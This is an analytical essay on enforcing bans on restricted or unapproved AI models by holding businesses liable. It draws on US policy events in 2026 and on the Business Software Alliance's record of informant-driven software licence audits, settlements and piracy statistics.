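# Enforcing restrictions on AI models by holding businesses liable

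## The proposal and the problem it answers

Governments sometimes prohibit people within their borders from using a particular AI model. They may judge it dangerous, distrust the country it came from, or require an approval that its developer never obtained. A restricted model is any model under such a rule, and an unapproved model is one restricted because it lacks the required approval. These rules are harder to enforce than to write, because many capable models are now open-weight, which means that the developer publishes the weights (the numbers produced by training) and anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines. One answer is organizational liability, which targets businesses instead of individual users by making a business legally responsible for what people do within it or through its services. Another is technical detection, which can replace or supplement liability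 and involves monitoring networks, computers or the output of models to find forbidden use.

A short version of the idea appeared on 25 June 2026 in an exchange between an online commentator who writes as prinz and Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. prinz proposed banning enterprise use of non-approved models, with severe criminal penalties for anyone who used such a model to harm people. Mollick argued that this would in effect ban open-weight models in US companies, even though anyone could still download them. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* linked Mollick to a related warning that the government could intervene in open models once officials saw the most capable ones as security risks.

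Mollick's conclusion depends on whether open-weight models have any route to approval, since companies could go on using those a government approved. In August 2026 they seemed to have none. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wrote that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently left them out. If Congress had made that review the test for enterprise use, every open-weight model, including the harmless ones, would have failed by default. Companies also adapt open models to their own data, and approval of the original would not obviously cover the modified version.

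In early December 2026, the US had no general ban on the commercial use of Chinese, open-weight or unapproved models, though there were bills and narrower orders. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, the White House once considered an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach; officials worried about stifling innovation stopped it and several other drafts. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not used the Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist, against Chinese developers over their alleged copying of American models. That month the Department of Homeland Security ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer's model family, off federal civilian systems, but the order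 did not cover private computers, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. A Reuters story, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), described a milder plan for businesses that officials were discussing in November, which would make companies post their use of Chinese models on their websites.

### Why individual use is hard to see

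A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. Every request passes through the provider, who knows which account sent it, bills for it and can refuse later requests from that account. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* states that providers of closed models, whose weights stay private, keep full control over how people deploy and use them.

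In June 2026, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic, a US developer, to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes the company as saying that it therefore had to disable both models for all its customers. The government was able to cut off access with one order to one company, without having to find any users.

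Nobody can do this to a model whose weights are already public. An industry open letter defending open weights, published on Microsoft's website (Microsoft, 2026), concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. The law firm Paul, Weiss, commenting on the Anthropic order, likewise said that action after release will not always succeed, particularly with open models.

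Suppose a company wants to run a restricted open-weight model quietly. An engineer downloads the weights from a public repository such as Hugging Face, or copies them from someone who already has them. The repository may log the download, but a second-hand copy leaves no such log. The engineer loads the file onto a server in the company's own building, and staff send prompts and receive answers over the office network, so neither has to cross the public internet. An outsider might learn that the company bought specialised chips and uses a lot of electricity, but a permitted model needs the same chips and electricity. If the company rents the server, the cloud provider could discover the model, though a provider that rents out whole machines does not ordinarily inspect the files on them. If customers use the model, outsiders see its output, but under whatever name the company has chosen for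 it.

So enforcement depends on whether a third party or the user controls the computer that runs the model. Whether the weights are public doesn't settle this, because a cloud company can host an open-weight model, and it can then bill customers and shut off their access, much as Anthropic could.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) spent seven months investigating American use of Chinese models together with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees found that such use was already widespread and that much of it was hard to track, since a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products. Payment records are little help in tracking it either. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb, the short-term rental platform, and DoorDash, the food delivery company, both run Chinese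 models and had paid the developers nothing. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which the public learned only because an independent developer identified the base model.

The investigation also supports the case for organizational liability, because the committees learned a great deal through document requests and briefings. DoorDash told them that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. Airbnb described customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, including one that summarised about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Companies keep accounts, approval records and evaluation files, and employ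 engineers who know what is on the servers, whereas a person with a home computer may have no records at all. However, all three companies were answering questions about lawful conduct, and a company facing criminal penalties would have every reason to keep fewer files and answer more narrowly.

### Three aims that a restriction may have

People who argue over whether such a ban "works" often have different purposes in mind, and a business ban serves some of those purposes much better than others.

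One aim of a restriction is to keep a model out of ordinary commerce. The House chairmen worry about this kind of commercial use. They compare Chinese models to equipment from the telecoms makers Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. A restriction with this aim can succeed if most companies choose something else, even if a few secretly violate it. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. That is a serious criticism of a security measure, but a commercial restriction is meant to stop legitimate companies, so the ban Peng describes would achieve its aim. The aim itself is also disputed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026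 that barring US businesses from these models would shield American AI companies from competition without addressing his main security concerns.

A narrower aim is to protect government and critical systems such as power grids and water supply. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House chairmen recommended barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive critical infrastructure functions. Enforcement is easier here because the organizations are relatively few, the government knows who they are, and many already answer to it through contracts or licences. But the tolerance for failure is much lower, because one compromised model at one grid operator could cause the harm the restriction is meant to prevent. A restricted model may also be built into another company's product. The federal order against DeepSeek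 extends to outside services built on it, and Udinmwen describes tracking those services as a major challenge. The chairmen's proposed solution is an "AI bill of materials" that tells buyers which models are behind a product.

The most demanding aim is to prevent catastrophic misuse, such as a large cyberattack or an engineered disease. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that users can strip the safeguards from the newest open-weight model of Zhipu, a Chinese developer, for a few thousand dollars in computing costs, and that a US developer found the model able to build complete cyber exploits on its own. MacCarthy recounts a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an open Chinese model, with its guardrails already removed, how to make poliovirus for a pandemic. The model answered, though the test doesn't show whether the answer would have worked in a laboratory.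 Amodei objects that a business ban does nothing to prevent such misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. An attack in South Korea that the committees themselves cite as a warning tends to support his objection. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with an open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. A rule about which models the banks could use would not have hindered the attacker.

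MacCarthy makes the best case on the other side. He argues that would-be attackers still have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of these. A ban would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary people would not look for them. He accepts that users and facilities outside US jurisdiction remain a gap, and he proposes cooperation with China to close it. The argument is reasonable, but a ban cannot recall copies that people made before it took effect, and a determined attacker needs only one. His argument also supports a different duty from prinz's, since it would make the platforms that distribute and host models liable. If he is right, prinz's ban on enterprise use adds little to platform liability. The other half of prinz's proposal, the criminal penalties, does address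 misuse directly, but they apply only after someone has been harmed.

### When a company would obey

Hidden use does not make a rule useless, since people obey plenty of rules that they could break unseen. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of when they will in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), where he treated offenders as people who weigh what they gain against what they risk. For a company, let $g$ be the money it gains by breaking the rule, $p$ the chance that an enforcer catches and punishes it, and $F$ the penalty. Breaking the rule brings in $g$ and costs $F$ with probability $p$, so the expected profit is $g - pF$. A company that cares only about money complies when this is negative, that is, when

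$$pF > g.$$

The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of being punished, and it has to exceed what a company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a company would save $2 million by running a restricted model. If the chance of punishment is one in fifty, the penalty must exceed $100 million before the company is better off obeying. If the chance is one in four, the penalty only has to exceed $8 million. These figures are invented, but they show why an enforcer who rarely sees violations would want very large fines.

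The gain $g$ is the restricted model's advantage over the best permitted substitute, which can be much smaller than the model's total value to the company. DoorDash told the committees that it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that one model, embedded in a larger system, might take six months to replace. For most of its uses, even a modest expected penalty could be enough to make the company switch, but it might be tempted to keep using the embedded model. The gain also changes with the market. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, attributes interest in open-weight models to rising fees for hosted ones and to the many everyday tasks that do not need the best model available. A cheap American open-weight model of similar quality would reduce $g$ without any inspections.

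The condition rests on several assumptions, and for AI models some of them are shaky:

- The company is indifferent to risk and cares only about money. Many companies obey the law out of habit or for the sake of their reputation, which makes compliance easier to get than the formula implies. Someone planning a mass attack is not weighing money at all.
- It knows $p$ and $F$, at least roughly. Under a new law nobody does, and companies would be acting on guesses and on news of the first few cases.
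- It can pay. A start-up with $1 million in assets cannot lose $100 million, so for that start-up $F$ is in effect $1 million, short of prison for its managers.
- It decides as one body, and knows what it is running. In practice an employee may use a model that the employer never approved, or the company may buy a product without knowing whose model is inside.
- It cannot change $p$. Real companies can rename files, keep fewer records or move the work to a contractor abroad.
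- The enforcer punishes only violators. If a company that obeys still faces a chance $q$ of the same penalty by mistake, obeying lowers its risk only by the difference, and the condition becomes $(p-q)F > g$.

The last of these matters because an enforcer who cannot reliably tell a restricted model from a permitted one raises both $p$ and $q$ by accusing more companies. The incentive to obey may then hardly change.

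## How software licences were enforced against businesses

Software publishers have faced a similar problem for decades, because a company could buy one copy of a program and install it on fifty computers without the publisher knowing. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group that Microsoft helped to found in 1988, pursues these companies on behalf of members such as Adobe and Autodesk. BSA rewards informants only for reports about organizations, and its published terms exclude reports about people who install unlicensed software at home for their own use. The scheme is therefore a close precedent for a model ban that applies to businesses but not individuals.

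### From a tip to a settlement

Most cases begin with a report from an employee. ITBusiness.ca's *Busting software piracy*, a reprint of a 2009 Computerworld investigation, follows one report that an IT coordinator sent through the BSA's website in July 2009. According to the coordinator, the employer had bought one copy of Adobe Acrobat Pro and five copies of Microsoft Office, and was using them on 69 computers. The BSA asks every informant how many computers the company has and how many licences it bought, so a good tip already includes a rough version of the count the company will later have to do itself.

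BSA staff then question the informant about meetings and memos that might support the story, and ask the publisher what it has sold to the company. Jennifer Blank, the BSA's senior director of legal affairs, said that a tip about 100 copies of an antivirus program, for example, is worthless if the publisher's records show that the company bought 100 licences. These records have gaps because publishers sell through many resellers, though makers of engineering software tend to keep detailed records. The BSA goes ahead only if all its members agree, and Blank said it also considers whether the case is big enough to justify the legal fees.

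Next, a law firm writes to the company's chief executive. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *How the BSA Nets Piracy Suspects*, the lawyers usually say they suspect the company of copyright infringement, mention penalties of up to $150,000 per work, and offer to stay out of court if the company audits its own computers. They also tell it not to buy the missing licences in the meantime. Tom Adolph, a lawyer who has defended such companies, called that instruction improper, since a case can last a year or two.

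In the self-audit, the company lists every copy of the BSA members' programs on every machine it controls and matches the copies with proof of purchase. The shortfall for each program is the number of copies installed minus the number of licences the company can document. If the IT coordinator was right and both programs were on all 69 machines, that employer was 68 licences short for Acrobat and 64 short for Office. The Associated Press' *Software Piracy Fight Makes Enemies* (2007) reports that the BSA treated a program as pirated if the company had no receipt, however old the purchase, even if it had the box or a certificate of authenticity.

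The BSA then demands a payment, generally at least twice the retail price of the missing licences, and the two sides negotiate the amount and whether the BSA may publicise it. The company also has to make sure its software is properly licensed. *BSA Collects $2M For Pirate Offenses* (Mark, 2006) reports that 19 companies settled for a total of more than $2 million in July 2006, and that each agreed to delete its unlicensed copies, buy any replacements it needed and manage its software better. The eight companies in BSA's *Record Period of Settlements Underscores Persistent Software Piracy Problem in the U.S* (2012) made much the same promises and paid between $120,000 and $625,000.

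A company can refuse all this. Robert Scott, another defence lawyer, points out that nobody who receives a BSA letter has a legal duty to cooperate. The BSA can respond by suing or, if it suspects that the company will destroy evidence, by asking a judge to approve a raid. Jackson describes in *The method to BSA's madness* how BSA accountants arrive with laptops and a few US marshals, check each computer and ask for the licences. The BSA needs an informant willing to go on the record for such a raid.

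Informants also discourage companies from under-reporting in the self-audit, because a company counts its own copies without knowing how much the BSA has already heard. In June 2008 the BSA sued Taney Engineering, a Nevada company, because its audit report differed widely from the informant's account, and Taney later paid $205,000. CIO Australia's *The informant's story* (2018) describes a device maker with about 30 employees that wiped its computers after receiving an audit letter and denied everything. An employee whom the magazine calls Chris took screenshots of a shared file store's log, which recorded who had submitted each file since the first one. The company then blamed a couple of bad employees, later said there were just a few copies, and settled for more than A$100,000.

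### The law behind the letter

The BSA can get this far without going to court because a business that lost there could owe so much. US law lets a copyright owner ask for statutory damages, which the court sets within a fixed range, without having to prove what the copying cost. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2024), the range is $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and the court can award up to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful.

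Statutory damages are set per work, which here means per program, and the number of copies does not change the range. According to official notes printed with the U.S. Code, one infringer of one work owes a single award, however many times it infringed. So a company that wilfully puts one program on 500 computers risks at most $150,000 in statutory damages, while a company that wilfully copies five programs once each risks up to $750,000.

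The Associated Press illustrates the BSA's pricing with a $300 package of Microsoft Office. The BSA might value it at the separate prices of Word, Excel and the other parts, more than $1,000 in all, and then at least double the total. For a company with 20 unlicensed copies, the licences would have cost $6,000, and the BSA would ask for more than $40,000. If a court counted Office as one work, it could award up to $150,000 against a wilful infringer, but no more than $30,000 against a careless one. Neil MacBride, then the BSA's head of legal affairs, called the statutory sums "draconian" and presented the BSA's lower demands as a break for violators. In this example, a deliberate pirate would get a break, but a careless company would be asked for more than a court could award, at least before legal costs. Scott argues that the law does count Office as one work, because the statute treats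 all the parts of a compilation that way. The BSA says he misreads the word "compilation".

The company may also have to pay the other side's legal fees. Managers have a further reason to settle, because wilful copying for commercial gain is a crime, as Sprague and Fish (2005) note in *Beware of the Watchdog*, a guide for Michigan lawyers. Making ten copies worth more than $2,500 in total within 180 days can bring up to five years in prison. Sprague and Fish add that most BSA settlements come to far less than the statute would allow.

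Publishers also audit their customers directly, under a different power. Sprague and Fish found that by 2005 most software licences had an audit clause, which requires the customer to submit to an audit and may make them pay for it if the publisher finds a breach. A publisher with such a clause needs no informant, and a customer who refuses an audit breaks the contract, whereas a company that ignores a BSA letter only takes the risk that the BSA will sue. The BSA may also be able to rely on these clauses, because it acts for the publishers. That probably explains why TorrentFreak's *BSA Pays Disgruntled Employees to Rat on 'Pirating' Bosses* describes companies as contractually obliged to accept BSA audits, while Scott says that they need not cooperate. A government enforcing a model ban would usually have no contract with the companies concerned, so it would need a statute to give it either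 power.

### How many companies paid

The fullest figures are for the United States in 2008. The BSA received more than 2,500 reports that year, asked for 920 audits and took one case to court. Computerworld's *Blowing the Whistle* (2009) adds that the BSA settled 588 cases for a total of $9.5 million, or about $16,000 a case.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the expected penalty, $pF$ in Becker's model. By the Census Bureau's count, the country had about 5.9 million firms with employees. If every firm had been equally likely to pay, the chance of a settlement in 2008 was about one in 10,000, and

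$$pF \approx \frac{588}{5{,}900{,}000} \times \$16{,}000 \approx \$1.60.$$

That figure is too low for a firm that was using unlicensed software, because it also counts the many firms that weren't. If one firm in five was, the figure rises to $8, and if only one in a hundred was, it rises to $160. The settlements also leave out lawyers' fees and the cost of replacement licences, and a firm that stayed short of licences for ten years ran the risk ten times. But even $160 is about half the price of that one Office package, so a firm that knew these odds and cared only about money would have gone on copying.

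Firms also did not share this average risk equally. The BSA collected about $3,800 per tip and settled roughly one case for every four tips. The risk was almost nil for a company with contented staff but might have been considerable for one that had just fired its IT manager. Bob Kruger, who ran BSA enforcement until 2005, told Jackson that it was "very easy to get caught", because companies assume that they will never have a disgruntled employee.

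The BSA told CIO Australia that informants helped with 90 to 95 per cent of its Australian settlements. Automation World's *Manufacturing Tops Software Piracy List* (2009) reports that about 77 per cent of American informants described themselves as IT personnel, who install the software and know what the company paid for.

It is less clear that rewards attracted informants. The BSA began offering up to $50,000 in 2005 and raised the limit to $200,000 in 2006 and $1 million in 2007. Under its published terms, it pays the full million only when a company pays more than $15 million, but the largest settlement it had reached by 2007 was $3.5 million. In a typical case, which settles for $15,000 to $100,000, an informant can get up to $5,000 at the BSA's discretion, and gets nothing if the case becomes a lawsuit. InternetNews' *BSA Awards Software Piracy Bounties* reports that the first three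 rewards totalled $15,500, after more than 2,000 tips. All three recipients had already left the companies they reported. In 2008, 42 people shared $136,100, according to The Register's *BSA* (2009).

The BSA's totals show no surge in leads after it began offering rewards. Before the scheme existed, Kruger told Jackson that the BSA received about 1,500 hotline calls a year and about as many emails, or around 3,000 leads. In 2008, when the advertised reward was at its highest, the BSA received about 2,500 reports. It may have counted calls and reports differently, and the rewards may have attracted better-informed people. Blank said in 2007 that the higher limit was bringing in more leads, and also that about half of all informants wanted no money. Governments that pay informants offer far larger sums, so the BSA's experience is weak evidence of what those would achieve.

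More tips do not necessarily lead to more penalties. The BSA's Australian leads rose from 73 in 2015 to 200 in 2016 and 308 in 2017, but its settlements there fell from a record A$589,000 in 2016 to about A$347,000, from 28 cases, in 2017. Someone still has to investigate each lead. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the BSA relied much more on the courts. Out-Law's *BSA wins €4 million in unlicensed software fines* reports 1,372 court-approved raids and 1,203 legal actions in a single year, which produced less than €4 million.

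### Who paid, and what they complained about

The Associated Press found that small businesses paid almost 90 per cent of the $13 million that the BSA collected from North American companies in 2006. The ABA Journal's *Computer Cops on the Case* mentions action against firms with about half a dozen employees. The BSA's leaders say they concentrate on small businesses because unlicensed use is most common there. Software consultants reply that large companies break the same rules but have the staff and lawyers to stay out of trouble.

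The BSA asked Michael Gaertner, who ran a ten-person architectural firm in Texas, for $67,000, most of a year's profit. The case eventually cost him $40,000. He said that some employees had broken company rules by installing programs they found on their own when they couldn't open their drafting files, and that he had lost the receipts for software he had bought. MediaLab Ventures paid $125,000 after an audit found 12 per cent of its software out of compliance, much of it unused. Violations like these can start when an engineer gets a new computer, the receptionist gets the old one, and nobody removes the drafting program that the receptionist will never open.

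The receipt rule weakens deterrence the most, because it makes companies pay again for software they already bought. Sprague and Fish write that most companies do not keep proofs of purchase, and that the BSA often demands payment for lawful copies as a result. The chance of this happening to a company that obeyed is $q$. A manager who expects to pay after an audit whether or not the company bought its licences gains less by buying them, and may reasonably decide to invest in record-keeping instead.

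Robert Holleyman, the BSA's president, replied that managing licences is not necessarily complex and that most users do it successfully. Blank said that the BSA did not pursue occasional missing licences. But in 2005 it had sought $16,500 from Mediaport Entertainment, a Utah company, over two unlicensed copies of Microsoft software that retailed for $6,500. Blank told the Associated Press that she did not recall the case.

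Companies also object to the informants. Scott, who told TorrentFreak that he had handled more than 250 BSA cases, says the typical case starts with a disgruntled employee or former employee who wants the reward. At Fuzzy's Radiator, a Texas repair shop, the BSA's letter came shortly after the in-house IT person left. The company froze salaries while it faced a claim that could have reached millions, and it settled for a fraction of that. In the worst case, an IT employee causes the violation and then reports it. The BSA does not reward anyone who installed the unlicensed software, unless a supervisor ordered it, but it can still bring the case.

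Kruger did not deny that informants had grudges, but told Jackson that a vendetta can come with good information. Checking a tip against the publisher's sales records is a real safeguard against invented stories, but a much weaker one against a true report of a violation that the informant arranged. Blank describes the informants more kindly, saying that most feel they have professional credentials to protect. Chris, in Australia, seems to fit this description. He was angry that his employer guarded its own intellectual property while stealing other people's.

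The BSA keeps the settlement money to fund its own work and passes none of it to the publishers. Each case therefore helps to pay for the next, which gives the BSA an incentive to enforce that a government regulator would normally lack. Critics say it also gives the BSA a reason to pursue whoever will pay. Some targets retaliated against the publishers. Ernie Ball, a maker of musical instruments, settled for $90,000 after a raid, and Microsoft then sent other businesses in the region a flyer that used the company as a warning. Ernie Ball's chief executive moved the whole firm to open-source software.

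### Whether unlicensed use fell

The usual evidence is the piracy rates that the BSA has published with the market research firm IDC since 2003, and with another consultant before that. Each rate is the share of installed software that nobody paid for. The table shows figures for several places from the Associated Press, Automation World, TechNewsWorld, Out-Law, BSA and TorrentFreak's *Hundreds of Paid Informants Help to Rat Out Software Pirates*.

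| Year | United States | United Kingdom | China | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | – | – | about 96% | 43% |
| 2003 | 22% | 29% | 92% | 36% |
| 2004 | 21% | 27% | – | – |
| 2006 | 21% | 27% | 82% | 35% |
| 2008 | 20% | 27% | – | 41% |
| 2009 | – | 27% | – | 43% |
| 2011 | 19% | – | – | – |
| 2013 | 18% | – | – | – |

The American piracy rate had been above 30 per cent in the 1990s, and Kruger gave the BSA some of the credit for the fall to 22 per cent. After that it hardly moved, despite the million-dollar reward and the more aggressive campaign of those years. BSA (2009) said that progress in the United States had stalled. The rise in the world rate after 2006 is weak evidence about enforcement, since the BSA attributed much of it to growing computer sales in emerging markets, where piracy was more common. The world rate rose in 2008 even though the rate fell in 57 of the 110 countries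 in the study.

Nobody observed these rates directly. IDC estimated how much software a typical computer in a country carried, multiplied up to the whole country, and subtracted what publishers had sold. With $I$ for the software installed and $L$ for the software paid for, the rate is

$$r = \frac{I - L}{I}.$$

Because piracy is calculated by subtracting the programs paid for from the programs installed, a small error in the number installed, $I$, produces a large error in the piracy rate, $r$. If IDC estimates that 100 million programs were installed and 80 million were paid for, the rate is 20 per cent. If only 95 million were actually installed, the true rate is just under 16 per cent, and a quarter of the 20 million copies counted as pirated did not exist.

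The estimates of $I$ were sometimes weak. Geist (2009) pointed out that the BSA had reported a fall in Canadian piracy from 33 to 32 per cent without surveying anyone in Canada. Ivan Png, an economist at the National University of Singapore, examined the whole method in *On the Reliability of Software Piracy Statistics* and concluded that the change of consultant and method in 2003 inflated rates by almost four percentage points on average. He also argued that studies using the figures for 2002 and earlier had more likely explained the demand for legal software per computer than piracy. The BSA replied, in E-Commerce Times' *BSA's $53B Global Piracy Tab Grossly Inflated, Argue Skeptics*, that its figures were the best available and that sales fall when piracy rises, whatever the exact loss.

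Png's criticism implies that the true fall in American piracy from the 1990s to 2003 could have been larger than the published one, if the later figures were too high. But the earlier figures are too doubtful to give a reliable size for the fall. The later fall, three points between 2004 and 2013, is smaller than the average error he found.

The rates also combine home and business use, which is a worse problem for this purpose. The BSA audited only organizations, while home computers tend to carry more pirated software, and Out-Law reports that strong consumer sales kept the British rate level in 2009. Businesses could therefore have become much more law-abiding without visibly changing the national figure, or home users could have caused a fall for which the BSA took credit.

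Athey and Stern (2013), in *The Nature and Incidence of Software Piracy*, measured piracy directly, using records that computers running Windows 7 sent to Microsoft when checking for updates. Both economists had been consulting researchers at the company. The records showed which product key, the code that unlocks a copy, each of 10 million sampled machines had used. Athey and Stern counted a machine as pirated only if it failed their test at every check, for example by using a key that belonged to Dell on a computer that Dell had not made. About a quarter of the machines failed. The rate was under 3 per cent in Japan and close to 60 per cent in China, Russia and Brazil. Countries with stronger legal institutions had less piracy than others with similar incomes.

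Athey and Stern also tested the effect of blocking the Pirate Bay, the largest source of pirated files, which Finland, India and the United Kingdom each did at different times in 2011 and 2012. They compared piracy before and after each block with piracy in similar countries and found no evidence of an effect. Part of the reason may be that pirates needed very little. Twelve leaked keys accounted for more than 90 per cent of the piracy Athey and Stern observed, and websites all over the internet published the keys with instructions.

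This study is often relevant to arguments about whether enforcement works, but it did not test the BSA's kind of enforcement. It excluded machines with volume licences, the contracts under which large organizations buy Windows, and did not look at audits or tips. The result bears more on MacCarthy's proposal to make download platforms answerable for dangerous models, and it is discouraging because blocking one well-known source did little once copies were widely available.

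Several other things could explain why most American businesses paid for their software. In 2001 Microsoft began to require product activation for Windows and Office, which meant a program had to check in with the company to keep working. This made casual copying around an office harder while the published piracy rate was falling, although the leaked keys show that a determined user could get past it. The BSA's *PC Software Piracy in Canada at its Lowest Amidst Global Recession* credits enforcement, but also technical copy protection, education and publishers' compliance programmes. CDRinfo's *A Fifth of PC Software in United States is Pirated* reports that the BSA's study for 2008 also named cloud computing.

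Subscriptions came too late to explain the early fall, but they have probably mattered more since. In 2013 Adobe stopped selling new versions of its main design programs and offered them only by subscription, with regular checks on the customer's account. A publisher that runs its program on its own servers has even more control, much like the provider of a hosted model. The software industry therefore partly solved its enforcement problem by redesigning its products so that publishers could monitor their users. A government cannot add such monitoring to model weights that people have already downloaded.

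Lower prices reduce the gain from copying, but Athey and Stern doubted that a cheap basic edition of Windows would tempt pirates who could get the most expensive edition free. That most expensive edition accounted for about 70 per cent of the piracy in their data.

The programme may also have worked through fear. A manager who had read about a $300,000 settlement, or heard one of the BSA's "Nail Your Boss!" advertisements, had no way of knowing that the odds were about one in 10,000. The BSA encouraged this fear by publicising settlements, naming the company where it could, and advertising in one region at a time. If managers overestimated $p$ by a factor of a hundred, a small programme could have deterred many more companies than we would expect from the actual odds. According to TorrentFreak, the spokesman for the BSA's Czech branch told Radio Prague that the reward campaign had helped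 convince companies that the legal risk was not worth it. He cited a fall in the Czech rate from 37 to 34 per cent, which is the same kind of weak evidence as the American figures.

Those regional campaigns could have provided a much better test. Comparing business software sales in cities with and without a campaign would have separated the BSA's influence from that of activation or prices, but the published rates are national. The pandemic offered a weaker test. Vondran Legal's *Whistleblower Informant or Corporate Sabotage Defamer*, a page by a law firm that sells its services to companies facing audits, says that the BSA stopped sending audit letters when the pandemic began and resumed in 2022. Any rise in copying during those two years would be hard to interpret because so much else about office computing changed.

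The BSA certainly made several hundred companies a year buy licences after a settlement. The threat of enforcement probably also made some other companies buy licences they would otherwise have skipped, but how many is unknown.

### Suits against individuals

American record companies instead pursued individuals who shared music over the internet. Their trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America, began taking legal action in 2003 and had targeted about 35,000 people by December 2008, when it announced an end to the mass suits. Most settled for a few thousand dollars. The record companies used the same statutory damages as the BSA, and since each song counts as a work, the totals rose quickly. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman who fought her case through several trials, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs, or $9,250 a song.

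A file-sharer's chance of being sued was small, but no smaller than a company's chance of paying the BSA. The record companies pursued about 7,000 people a year out of some tens of millions who shared files, or more than one in 10,000. File-sharing still remained common, and the record industry stopped suing file-sharers, while the BSA continued its audits. The BSA still invites tips through *Report the Use of Unlicensed Software*.

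A settlement with a company can bring hundreds of computers into compliance, and the company can usually pay. A settlement with a household changes the behaviour of only a few people and may barely cover the legal fees, and a family that owes $222,000 probably has too few assets to pay.

Unlike the BSA, the record companies could find violators without an informant. People who shared music offered their files to strangers, so investigators could join the same network, note the internet addresses and go to court for the names. Someone who runs a restricted model at home doesn't have to share anything, so an investigator would have no public upload to watch. A household also has no IT coordinator who knows how many licences it bought and could report it.

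## The legal duty on businesses that use a model

Software publishers could threaten businesses because copyright law already forbade unlicensed copying. No general law forbids an American business to run a restricted model, so a government that wants to use the same method must first create a legal duty not to run one. The duty would fall on deployers, the organizations that use a model in their work or products, rather than on the developers that make models. American officials and legislators have tried or discussed four kinds of rule, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

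| Rule | Who must obey | What it forbids | State of mind the government must prove | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Companies that use Chinese models | Keeping that use quiet | Undecided | Undecided |
| Contract condition | Companies that sell to the government | Using a listed model, either on the contract or anywhere in the business | None to end the contract; knowledge or recklessness to sue over a false claim | The agency that buys, and the Justice Department |
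| Trade prohibition | Every person and company under US jurisdiction | Dealing with a listed foreign developer, or using its product | None for a civil fine; wilfulness for a crime | Commerce or Treasury, and the Justice Department for crimes |
| Approval requirement | Developers, and users if Congress adds them | Releasing an unapproved model, or using one | Whatever Congress chooses | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |

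### Disclosure

A disclosure rule would let a company use any model as long as it told the public. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed a disclosure plan. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes the plan as a "name and shame" campaign, meant to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether officials would write a formal rule. Until they do, nobody can say which agency would enforce the duty or whether an honest omission would violate it.

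They would also have to define what counts as using a model. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI ran "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it used a few Chinese ones, all through approved American providers. Thomson Reuters, the news agency's owner, also uses Qwen, but has "substantially retrained" it and runs it on its own infrastructure. Companies could avoid a rule limited to unmodified models by retraining them, but a rule covering every model derived from a Chinese one would require companies to know the origins of the AI in each product they buy.

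The Federal Trade Commission can already act against a business that deceives consumers, without having to prove intent. A business that posted a false notice on its website might therefore face some legal risk even under a loosely written plan. But the Commission would find it much harder to act against a business that posted no notice, unless a statute required one.

Publicity seems to be a weak deterrent so far. The House committees wrote to Airbnb about its Chinese models earlier in the year, and it was still using some in November, though its careful wording suggests it disliked the attention. The government has also undercut its own message by using a Chinese model itself. Reuters found in September that a federal website was running one from Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations. Disclosure might be more useful as a first step, because it would give officials a list of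 the companies a stricter rule would affect.

### Conditions on government contracts

A government can refuse to buy from companies that use a restricted model, and Congress has already done this on a small scale. Section 1532 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek and its parent High Flyer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The full text, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, also bars contractors from using this AI "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the Pentagon.

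Under that wording, a company that designs radars for the Pentagon may not use DeepSeek in the design work, but its marketing department may use it to write advertisements for civilian customers. The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban case by case for research, national security testing, military operations and mission-critical functions. The section does not mention intent or knowledge, so a contractor whose engineer secretly used DeepSeek on the radar would apparently be in breach even if no manager knew. That is strict liability, which needs no proof of intent or carelessness. But the section sets no fine, so the Pentagon would have to rely on its ordinary remedies, such as ending the contract or excluding the company from future ones.

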